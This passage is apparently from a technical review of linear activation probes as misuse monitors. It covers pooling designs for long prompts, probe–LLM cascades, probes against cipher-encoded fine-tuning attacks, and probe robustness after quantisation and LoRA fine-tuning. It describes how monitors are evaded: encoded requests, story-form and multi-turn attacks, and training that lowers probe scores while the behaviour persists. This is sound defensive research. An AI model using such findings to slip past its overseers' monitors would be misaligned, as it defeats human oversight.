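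The design that the researchers selected for further experiments requires several neighbouring tokens to look harmful. For every run of ten tokens ending at token t, it computes an attention-weighted average

r_t = Σ a_j · (v·y_j) / Σ a_j, with a_j = exp(q·y_j)

where both sums cover only those ten tokens. The score is the highest r_t in the prompt. Text outside the window has no effect on r_t, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it. If the weights within a window are equal, a stray token that scores 4 among nine that score −1 gives only −0.5. The protection is weaker if the stray token also gets a high attention weight.

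The table compares the designs on long prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Running average of linear scores, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, ten heads | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, twenty heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
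| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The drop in missed attacks from 88% to 3% is therefore real, but it compares two probes at thresholds chosen on short prompts. Since the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, a lower threshold for those prompts might have caught more attacks. The researchers report no AUROC on long prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the 88% comes from the probe ranking attacks poorly against harmless prompts and how much from a threshold that was too high. The 3% also depends on how heavily the researchers weighted missed attacks. When they gave them a fifth as much weight, the selected design missed 10% of the long attacks, and its false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%.

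The second row is the pooling rule from Anthropic's 2025 study. It does poorly here, perhaps partly because the researchers had tuned the training set-up for larger probes. On public datasets, with activations from the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, their own linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for earlier researchers' logistic regression. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal regardless of the training set-up, but the set-up might explain some of the linear probes' other errors.

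An ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them, as the last row shows. Training on long prompts raised the cost 22-fold, mainly because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory. The rolling design comes close to the same result when trained only on short prompts.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search for designs. It tried about 2,500 and found variants of MultiMax on its own. The best one performed about as well as the rolling design, with no statistically significant difference. AlphaEvolve did get some feedback from long prompts during its search, though.

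### The probe and a prompted model

For comparison, Kramár and colleagues asked three Gemini models to decide whether each of the same prompts was an attempt at cyber misuse. This kind of separate classifier needs no training. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the three.

| Test set | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
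| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe is better than Flash at distinguishing security questions from attacks, at least at these thresholds, and it also misses fewer of the known jailbreaks. But Flash misses half as many attacks as the probe when they develop over several turns or take the form of a story. The training data contained just 41 multi-turn attacks and no story attacks, so a larger training set might narrow the gap. Neither safeguard is close to stopping a determined attacker.

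Using a prompted model doesn't solve the problem of long inputs either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three, missed 55.4% of the long attacks but only 11.4% of the short ones.

Kramár and colleagues combine the test results into one weighted error, which is 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for Flash-Lite. By these figures no probe beats Flash or Pro, although the researchers claim in places that their probes outperform language models. The combined figures are hard to check. Applying the stated weights to the published rates, and counting long ordinary prompts as ordinary traffic, gives about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash, though the ratio between the two is nearly the same. The confidence intervals are wide, and the researchers fairly describe the results elsewhere as "comparable". The cost difference is much clearer,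 since running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Flash on the same prompt.

### Sending only the doubtful cases on

Because the two safeguards make different mistakes, combining them in a cascade can improve on both. Google's cascade accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to the prompted model. In Anthropic's cascade, every high score leads to a second check.

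The cascade had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone when Flash handled 8% of the prompts. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error, because the probe correctly classified some prompts that Flash got wrong. The confidence intervals overlap here too, so the evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper.

Published figures for the cascade's savings differ. If 8% of prompts go to Flash and they are of average length, the cascade costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. Kramár and colleagues also report a cost of about a fiftieth for a cascade that beats Flash, and in an appendix they report that the best setting sends roughly 3% of prompts to Flash. They don't explain the differences. Even the smallest of these savings would matter to a host, whose costs could double, according to the researchers,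 if it monitored all traffic with a comparably capable model.

### The same comparison on open models

McKenzie and colleagues independently compared probes with prompted models, using models that anyone can download. Their Llama-3.3-70B probe for detecting high-stakes conversations had a mean AUROC of 0.916 over six test datasets. With prompting alone, two models of about 1 billion weights scored 0.71 and 0.77, Gemma-3-12B scored 0.91 and Gemma-3-27B scored 0.945. For prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the paper gives 0.970 in one place and 0.929 in another, both higher than the probe's score.

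The researchers also fine-tuned classifiers of up to 12 billion weights on the probe's training data. The probe did better than the 1-billion-weight classifiers and the one built from Gemma-3-12B, but tended to do worse than the one built from Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma result may be weak evidence about the effect of size, since the researchers suspect they didn't tune its training settings well enough. The probe did about as well as a medium-sized classifier, which is broadly in line with the Gemini results, although the tasks and measures differ.

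The two studies seem to disagree about pooling. McKenzie and colleagues got worse results from rules that take a maximum, including a maximum of rolling means, than from averages over the whole text. But their test conversations were at most about 4,000 tokens long, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. An attack in a million tokens of code is a small part of a very long text, so averaging could dilute its effect on the score. McKenzie and colleagues did see dilution on a small scale. The probe's score went down when they put a request for instructions on harassing people after a request for a travel itinerary.

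Their cascade saved less compute than Google's. Running the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B classifier on only the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain worked as well as running it on all of them, which cuts the classifier's compute by a factor of 2.5. But half of the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes. Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so a probe may be able to clear a larger share of it without the classifier.

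McKenzie and colleagues also tried to improve the probe on unfamiliar inputs by training it further on labelled conversations from the datasets it would later be tested on. As few as 32 examples gave a clear improvement, and with more examples the probe outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. They didn't give the fine-tuned classifiers the same extra training, so those might have improved as much.

### New inputs and new weights

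In both studies, the inputs change but the served model's weights stay fixed, so a probe should give the same prompt the same score next month as it does today. A developer can therefore collect the prompts the probe gets wrong, retrain the probe or change its pooling rule, and keep using the repaired probe for as long as the model is in service.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change the score even of a prompt in the probe's training set, and better pooling doesn't prevent this. If fine-tuning lowers every token's score by 5, each token of the attack in the earlier example scores −1, and a maximum misses the attack just as an average does. Rules that take a maximum could even be more sensitive to new weights. If fine-tuning randomly raises some tokens' scores and lowers others, the changes mostly cancel in an average over a long prompt, but a maximum picks out the largest increase. The Gemini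 experiments don't test this possibility.

Kramár and colleagues also do not report applying a trained probe to a later version of Gemini or to a fine-tuned copy. They tried their designs on Gemma 2 9B, but trained new probes for it. Retraining for a new Gemini version should need little compute. If all 3,175 training examples are under 10,000 tokens, as the short attacks are, the new model would have to process at most about 32 million tokens. Checking the new probe on long prompts takes far more compute, because the 812 harmless long prompts alone total about 730 million tokens. A fine-tuning service would have to repeat that check for every tuned model.

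## Probes and separate monitors on models tuned to use encoded text

A customer of a fine-tuning service can train a model to converse in encoded text, which a separate classifier may be unable to read. The tuned model must understand this text to answer it, so a probe on its activations might still recognise a harmful request. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, compared a probe with text-reading monitors on fine-tuned models. The probe caught the most harmful requests and raised few false alarms. But the researchers didn't test the models that use encodings on harmless requests, so it isn't clear whether the probe recognised harm in the encoded requests or only the encoding.

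### The models and the monitors

Youstra and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They chose a large model because smaller ones handled encoded text poorly. On encoded multiple-choice questions, the 8-billion-parameter version got 24% right, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version got 61%. Encoded text may therefore become a bigger problem as models improve.

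Each copy has a LoRA adapter of rank 8 in all its linear layers, including those below the probe.

Some of the copies represent legitimate customers' models. The researchers tuned these on general instructions, protein data, GPT-4 conversations or exam questions, and the benchmark tests them with both ordinary requests and harmful ones in plain English. Seven other copies each use a different encoding and comply with harmful requests written in it. The benchmark tests these only with encoded harmful requests, because the researchers did not define harmless use of such models.

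The separate monitor was a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024, prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. The researchers also had each tuned model judge its own input. A tuned model can read its encoding, but the customer who chose its training data could also have trained it to approve harmful requests. Both prompts included instructions to look for encoded messages, with examples. The linear probe read the last token's activation at layer 32 of 80 and gave a score from 0 to 1. OpenAI's moderation service, a small text classifier, served as a baseline.

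### Detection and false alarms

The table gives the share of harmful requests each monitor caught, on average and for the encoding it handled worst. The false-positive rates come from ordinary requests to the legitimate customers' models.

| Monitor | Average detection | Worst-case detection | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 5.8% |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
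| Probe, threshold 0.8 | 96.8% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate Claude model | 95.1% | 45.8% | 2.6% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 93.6% | 31.6% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the probe did better than the separate model in all three columns. The researchers' claim of over 99% detection is based on the average at a threshold of 0.5, where the probe also flagged 0.5% of harmless requests. A host that wanted almost no false alarms would have to accept a detection rate of 96.8%.

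The claim also depends on which encodings go into the average. The probe's training data included four of the seven encodings. Of the other three, two were related to those four and one came from a different family. The next table gives detection rates for each group.

| Monitor | Four encodings in the probe's training | Two related encodings | One unrelated encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% on each | 96.8% and 99.3% | 99.5% |
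| Separate Claude model | 45.8% on one, 100% on three | 100% and 80.7% | 100% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 99.7% and 88.5% | 99.7% |

The probe averaged 98.5% on the three new encodings, slightly below the claimed figure. Its rate was lowest on an encoding closely related to two it had trained on, so similarity to the training data doesn't explain the differences between encodings.

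The two tables give different lowest detection rates for the probe and for tuned models judging themselves. The probe's lowest rate is 98.7% in the first table and 96.8% in the detailed results, while self-monitoring's is 31.6% in the first table and 87.4% in the detailed results. The separate model's is 45.8% in both. Youstra and colleagues don't explain the differences. If 87.4% is right, self-monitoring did much better than the first table shows.

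The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on labelled requests in four encodings, while the prompted monitors had only instructions and a few examples. The researchers argue that the prompts gave those monitors an advantage on new encodings because they explicitly mentioned encoded text. They may be right, but a separate classifier trained on the same requests as the probe would have been a fairer comparison, and they did not test one. A newer frontier model might also do better than one from 2024.

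### Recognising harm or recognising an encoding

The separate model caught every harmful request in five of the seven encodings, but it may not have been able to read them. Its prompt told it to mark anything doubtful as unsafe, so it could have flagged those requests just because they were obviously encoded. A monitor that flagged all encoded text would get a perfect detection rate on these seven models without raising its false-positive rate, because none of the harmless test requests were encoded.

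The probe could have done the same. It could also have learnt to recognise the tuned models. If tuning a model to comply with harmful encoded requests adds 3 to the probe's raw score on every prompt, and 3 is enough to pass the threshold, the probe flags everything that model receives, including a request for a cake recipe. Testing on a new encoding wouldn't reveal this, because the model that uses it has been through the same kind of tuning. The researchers could have tested for this by sending harmless encoded requests to the same models and checking whether the probe scored them lower than harmful ones.

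Some evidence suggests that the probe does recognise harm, at least in plain English. It was 99.6% to 100% accurate on the legitimate customers' models, and these figures seem to include harmful requests. The moderation service scored 66% to 79% on six of the seven models, although it flagged 0.2% of harmless requests. Nearly all its errors must therefore have been harmful requests that it missed, and the probe caught almost all of these.

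However, this test was easy because the ordinary requests were mostly general instructions, exam questions and questions about proteins, which have little in common with openly harmful requests. Harmless security questions, like those in Kramár and colleagues' Gemini tests, would have been harder to tell from attacks.

A host might accept a probe that flags all encoded conversations, since few customers need them. But the probe could also flag a legitimate customer whose text merely looks unusual. It was at least 99.9% accurate on protein sequences, which are one example of such text. However, its training data included protein data, so this result is little evidence of how well it would handle other unusual text, such as a company's private shorthand.

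### What transfer means in this study

Youstra and colleagues conclude that their probe transfers across fine-tuned models and tracks features that persist through fine-tuning. They didn't train the probe on the original Llama model, however, so this isn't a result about frozen probes.

Instead, they pooled activations from eight tuned copies, four with legitimate uses and four with encodings, and trained one probe on all of them. They then tested it on new prompts in two settings:

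- **Tuned models from the training pool.** All four of the 100% detection rates above come from these. The probe had already learnt from activations computed with exactly these weights.
- **Tuned models outside the pool.** These comprise three models with legitimate uses and the three with new encodings. The probe had never read activations from these weights.

Only the second setting tests transfer, and the probe did well in it. This suggests that a host can use one probe to cover tuned models that didn't exist when the probe was trained. But pooling helps make this possible. A direction may separate harmful from harmless requests in the original model but stop doing so after some kinds of tuning. Training on eight tuned copies penalizes a probe for relying on such a direction, because doing so causes errors, but training on the original alone doesn't. The study therefore shows that some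 directions work across many tuned copies of one model, but not that a probe trained only on the original would find them.

Youstra and colleagues also varied the probe's training data. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success on new encodings, and adding a single family of encodings to its training data improved it sharply. They call the plain-text version insufficient, although they plot all the accuracies on a scale that starts at 93%. The experiment changes the kind of text and the tuned models together, so it can't separate the effect of new weights from the effect of unfamiliar input.

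The researchers also looked for other directions in the activations that reveal harm. They trained a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this 500 times. The AUROC stayed almost perfect for the first 100 directions and above chance until about the 300th. They warn that any single probe could therefore miss harm that shows up along other directions.

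This much redundancy mostly helps a host, because if fine-tuning spoils the direction a probe uses, there are probably others that a retrained probe could use, though a frozen probe can't switch to them. The redundancy may also partly reflect the design of the test. If encoded and ordinary requests differ in hundreds of ways, hundreds of directions will separate them, even if few of those directions have anything to do with harm.

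### Earlier evidence from sparse autoencoders

Youstra and colleagues chose a linear probe partly because of work from 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

h ≈ c + Σ f_i(h) · d_i, with f_i(h) = max(0, e_i·h + b_i)

Here d_i is the direction for feature i, and f_i(h) is the strength of that feature in h. Training determines the values of c, d_i, e_i and b_i. It also penalises large values of f_i(h), so that most features are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that the nonzero features correspond to things people can name, such as a loop in a Python program.

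The expression e_i·h + b_i has the same form as a linear probe. Running an unchanged sparse autoencoder on a tuned model is therefore a bit like testing thousands of frozen probes at once, although nobody trained them to detect harm.

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, July 2024) reported that sparse autoencoders trained on two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, also worked on the chat versions. The researchers had to exclude unusually large activations, which made up under 1% of the total. The method failed on Google's Gemma-2b, whose weights differed more than usual between the base and chat versions.

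Two months later, Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested models that other developers had tuned for a particular task.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, tuned on maths | Gemma-2b, tuned on Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations before and after tuning | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained, original model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
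| Variance explained, tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Average correlation of a feature's values before and after | 0.96 | 0.39 |

Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average activation. The value of −10.27 on the tuned Gemma model means that the autoencoder's squared error was more than eleven times that of always giving the average.

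The maths and Python models differ in more than their subject. The Python model's developer started from Gemma's chat version, so the model had been through two rounds of tuning since the autoencoder was trained, and the first round alone was enough to break the autoencoder. Both models also had all their weights tuned, rather than a LoRA adapter, which makes the results less directly applicable to hosted fine-tuning. Kutsyk and colleagues ran the comparison on the autoencoders' original training text, not on maths or code, where the changes might be larger.

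About 10% of the Gemma features they sampled still had a correlation above 0.8, though they warn that this could be noise. If it is real, some directions can survive tuning that ruins most others, and a host can't tell from an average over features whether its probe's direction is one that survives. They also suggest comparing activations before and after tuning to predict whether an autoencoder will transfer. This would take a host little effort, but the suggestion is based on two pairs of models.

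*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) makes use of the mismatch. It tunes a small Gemma 3 model on four tasks and runs autoencoders trained on the original model to find the features that each task disrupts. The 2024 results gave Youstra and colleagues a reason to try probes on tuned models, but did not justify assuming that a given probe would still work after tuning.

### From encoded text to ordinary tuning

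The best argument for the probe in this case is that the tuned model has learned the encoding and a separate classifier hasn't. The results fit this argument. On the two encodings where the separate model failed, it caught 45.8% and 80.7%, while the probe caught 100% and 99.3% with much less computation. A host worried about customers who hide their requests this way has a good reason to read activations, even if it also runs a separate classifier.

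Most customers have no such purpose, and a separate classifier can read their requests. The probe then loses this advantage. The comparison is closer to those on fixed weights, where probes did about as well as medium-sized classifiers, though the probe still depends on the tuned weights.

Youstra and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the probe. They call self-monitoring untrusted because the customer controls the model's training, but the customer's data also shapes the activations the probe reads. Fooling a hidden probe by choosing training examples is probably harder than teaching a model to reply "safe", but a customer could still try several tuning jobs and keep the one that triggers the fewest refusals.

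*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests ordinary persistence more directly. In four model families, probes trained on a base model to recognise harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on two successors, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model, even though the direction associated with safety had turned by up to 35°. Geometry helps explain this, because if the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turns by 35°, the gap between the two groups along the old w shrinks to cos 35°, or about 82% of its former size. The ranking then changes little unless the scores within each group also spread out.

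These probes had no pooled training, so the result is better evidence for frozen probes than the encoded-text study is. However, it comes from developers' own releases, whereas Duan's less favourable results come from LoRA tuning. The alarm rates were also much worse than the rankings. A threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Youstra and colleagues' false-positive rate of 0.5% might also be higher on such requests.

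## Ranking accuracy after quantisation and adapter fine-tuning

Frozen probes usually keep their ranking accuracy when a developer compresses a model, but they often lose some of it after fine-tuning. Duan trained probes on two open-weight models, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes on each version. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of the tests after compression and in 45% of those after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' activations usually still contained the information the probes needed, and Duan could restore the old probes without labelling any new prompts. But the benchmark uses small models, and most of its fine-tuning jobs trained safety or privacy behaviour, which few customers would ask for.

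### What the benchmark tests

The two models are Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each one, Duan trained linear probes to detect four properties of a prompt:

- harmful requests, using labelled prompts from a public collection called WildGuardMix
- personal information, using prompts that contain it and similar ones that don't
- unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose safe and unsafe halves use the same alarming words (one of the safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process)
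- high-stakes situations, using synthetic prompts made from templates

Duan calls the third one a refusal probe because a well-behaved model should refuse the unsafe prompts. But its labels describe the prompts, so it doesn't measure whether the model refuses.

The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers from 4 to 24. Each property has up to 1,000 prompts, 70% of them for training. At every layer, Duan trained five probes on different random samples of the training prompts.

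Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. The original models use 16 bits per weight. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the method rounds each weight to the nearest one. One of the five methods, SmoothQuant, also rounds the activations.

The other seven updates involve fine-tuning. Three are rank-16 LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more are the same adapters merged permanently into the model's weights. The last is a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by quantising the base model to 4 bits before training.

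A cell in the benchmark is one probe tested on one updated model. Two models, four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five probes would give 2,880 cells. No public version of Gemma existed for three of the quantisation methods, which removes 360 cells and leaves 2,520.

Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more, and an unusable probe as one whose AUROC ends up below 0.70. A probe that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 has therefore had a large drop but still counts as usable. All the probes started at 0.75 or higher.

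### Quantisation compared with fine-tuning

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ), Qwen only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations (SmoothQuant), Qwen only | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
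| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast holds for both models and for any limit from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, quantisation causes large drops in under 7% of cells, while every kind of fine-tuning causes them in over 35%. Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which tends to keep the activations the same too, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs.

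The percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters, four for each model. The merged adapters aren't separate evidence, since Duan included them only to confirm that merging makes no difference. The five probes at each layer also share most of their training data. Duan gives a confidence interval of 40% to 47% for LoRA's rate of large drops, but this treats the cells as independent, so the true interval must be wider. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times with different random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by up to 0.024. No single run was an extreme outlier, but that variation is large compared with a median loss of 0.037.

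A second study supports the contrast. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on XSTest and tested them on two Qwen models after quantisation and after fine-tuning on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the average change in AUROC over the six layers Duan used.

| Update | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
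|---|---|---|
| INT8 quantisation | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| NF4 quantisation | −0.036 | −0.002 |
| LoRA on refusals | −0.080 to −0.097 | −0.051 to −0.081 |
| QLoRA on refusals | −0.093 to −0.098 | −0.048 to −0.058 |

Quantisation had little effect on the larger model but a noticeable effect on the smaller one. This matters for Duan's results because 600 of the 840 quantisation cells come from the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. A host that quantises a small model should probably recheck its probes.

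Duan describes QLoRA as the most damaging update, but the higher rate in Duan's table may come mostly from the training data. The QLoRA adapter was trained only for safety, while the LoRA average also covers the general and privacy adapters. When Bakker and Louizos trained both kinds on the same refusal examples, QLoRA did about as much damage as LoRA on the smaller model and slightly less on the larger one.

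### Which probes lose accuracy

The frequency of large drops varied widely across the four properties. Duan reports them in 57% of cells for personal information and 8% for the refusal probe. These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the cells are quantisation cells, where large drops are rare. Only 16 of the benchmark's 768 large drops came from quantisation, so each property's rate for fine-tuning alone can be calculated to within a narrow range.

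| Property | Median AUROC before updates | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only | Unusable, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 43% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 6% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 31% | 6% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.993 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

After fine-tuning, the personal-information probes usually had a large drop, while the harmfulness probes had one about half the time. The personal-information probes also started with the lowest AUROC, so they had to lose only about 0.15 to become unusable, compared with about 0.25 for a typical harmfulness probe. The lower starting point explains some of the difference in the last column but none of the difference in large drops.

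Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow, surface-level property, and that the activations may represent it along directions in which they vary little. A small disturbance could then obscure the difference between the two groups of prompts. The privacy adapter may also have changed exactly what these probes read. But in a follow-up test on three of the updates, the personal-information probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each, including the safety-training updates, so the privacy adapter can't be the whole explanation.

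The good result for the refusal probe is harder to rely on. Duan concludes that a developer can retrain a behaviour without spoiling the probe for it, and reports median losses of 0.001 to 0.010 for this probe in the follow-up test. Bakker and Louizos used the same prompts and layers and one of the same models, but found average losses of 0.05 to 0.08 after refusal training. A few bad layers affect an average more than a median, which may account for part of the gap. The two studies also used different training examples.

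XSTest also helps to explain why *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports such favourable results. On XSTest, where Duan's probes also held up best, the AUROC of the paper's probes changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 when they were moved to a distilled or chat version of the same model. On a second set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053, so the result isn't peculiar to XSTest, but the study doesn't cover personal information. It also averages the activations of the last eight tokens, while Duan uses only the last one, and it chooses the best layer for each model.

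For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014 across all updates, but the share of high-stakes prompts they could catch at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. The second figure is rough because the test set had at most about 150 low-stakes prompts, and 1% of that is one or two prompts.

### Whether the information moves or disappears

A frozen probe can fail for two reasons. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, harmful prompts average (2, 0), benign ones average (0, 0), and the probe reads the first number. If fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (0, 2), the frozen probe can't separate the groups, but a new probe that reads the second number works as well as the old one did. Researchers call this drift. If fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (0, 0), which would be erasure, the difference between the groups is gone and a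 new linear probe can't separate them either.

To find out which had happened, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells and calculated

recovery = (new probe − frozen probe) / (original probe − frozen probe)

where each term is an AUROC. If the original probe scored 0.95, the frozen probe scored 0.85 on the updated model and a new probe scored 0.948, the recovery is 0.098 / 0.10, or 98%. The median over the 42 cells was 98.1%. The information had therefore survived almost completely in at least half of them. Duan does not report the worst cases, which would show whether fine-tuning sometimes erases it.

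Other studies also found drift. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued training small models and saw frozen probes fall almost to chance within 1,500 steps, although the information was still recoverable. *Feature Drift* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder features in base and chat models and concludes that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts rather than adding new ones. Drift can also result from training directly against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models with LoRA to lower their probe scores, and warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

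However, some training does cause erasure. Dingeto also trained models to bring their activations closer to a simplified reconstruction of them. New probes then failed too, even though the models predicted text as well as before. No ordinary customer would train a model this way, but the result shows that a host can't rule out erasure by checking that the model still writes well.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* measures how far apart two clusters of activations are in models whose safety training has been removed or altered, which is closer to what a customer might do. In one uncensored model, the clusters were still 5.45 standard deviations apart and the direction between them hadn't changed. In models with no safety training, including the Dolphin family, they were only 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations apart. If the scores in each cluster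 follow a normal curve, even a newly trained probe along that direction would have an AUROC of between 0.64 and 0.84. A customer who removes a model's safety training may therefore weaken the host's signal as well as shift it.

Duan also tested probes that read the model's response, in 12 cells. These probes lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt, possibly because fine-tuning trains the model on the answers and so changes the activations there most directly. Twelve cells are too few to establish how much larger the loss is, but the result is worrying for designs like Anthropic's production system, whose probe scores the answer as the model writes it.

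### Predicting which probes will fail

A host with many probes and tuned models would want to know which combinations to test first. Duan trained standard machine-learning models, such as random forests, to predict the change in AUROC for each cell from facts available before anyone tests the updated model. These include the kind of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between harmful and benign activations in the original model.

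Some properties and layers do badly under every kind of fine-tuning, so simple averages can predict a good deal. Duan therefore compared each predictor with the best of eight lookup tables, which give the average change for a particular combination, such as property and layer. The comparison uses the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predictor puts the cells in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

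| Left out of the predictor's training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

Duan had required a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four comparisons, and the predictor achieved it in three. Duan estimates that if a host can check only 30% of its cells, using the predictor to choose them finds up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods do.

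The first two rows probably overstate the gain. When Duan left out the LoRA updates, the training data still included merged versions of the same adapters, which had almost identical results. The predictor could use these results because its inputs include each adapter's purpose, whereas a lookup table with no entry for an update falls back on broader averages. The fourth row is the fairest test of whether the predictor has learnt something general, and it shows only a small gain. However, with only two models, the predictor had just one to learn from.

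The predictor is also less useful to a fine-tuning service than to a developer with a few releases. The service can use it to identify that a personal-information probe at a certain layer is at risk. But none of the predictor's inputs describes how an adapter has changed the activations, so two customers' adapters with the same stated purpose get the same prediction, even if one has barely changed the model.

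*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares activations before and after tuning, and reports that the angle by which the safety direction turned didn't predict how the probe's accuracy changed. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, and the probes on distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% implied by the angles. Some of the movement was apparently at right angles to w, where it doesn't affect the score. Duan recommends using the predictor only to decide what to check first, and still expects a host to retest its probes after fine-tuning.

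### Repairing a probe by realignment

If fine-tuning has only moved the information, a host can try to move it back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and the updated model, which gives a pair of activations for each prompt, and fitted a matrix A that maps the new activation to the old one. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activation. If φ(x) is the updated model's activation and h is the probe, the repaired score is

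h(Aφ(x)) = w·Aφ(x) + b = (Aᵀw)·φ(x) + b.

In the earlier example, A would turn (0, 2) back into (2, 0). The right-hand side shows that the repaired probe is still a linear probe, with direction Aᵀw. A host can compute this direction once, so the repair adds no computation when the model is in use.

Fitting A doesn't require labels, because the old probe has already learnt from them. If the host fits A by ordinary least squares, the result is the same as training a new linear probe to reproduce the old probe's scores on the original model. The method therefore takes little work, but the repaired probe will repeat the old one's mistakes and can't learn to recognise harm in text the original model couldn't understand. Realignment would help little with the encoded requests in Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues' study, for example, because the original model's activations for those requests are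 a poor guide to what they mean.

Duan tested the repair in 216 cases covering all four properties and three fine-tuning updates. In 105 of these, the probe hadn't lost enough accuracy to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so Duan never needed the more demanding options, such as training a new probe with labels. Random maps, and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, made the probes much worse.

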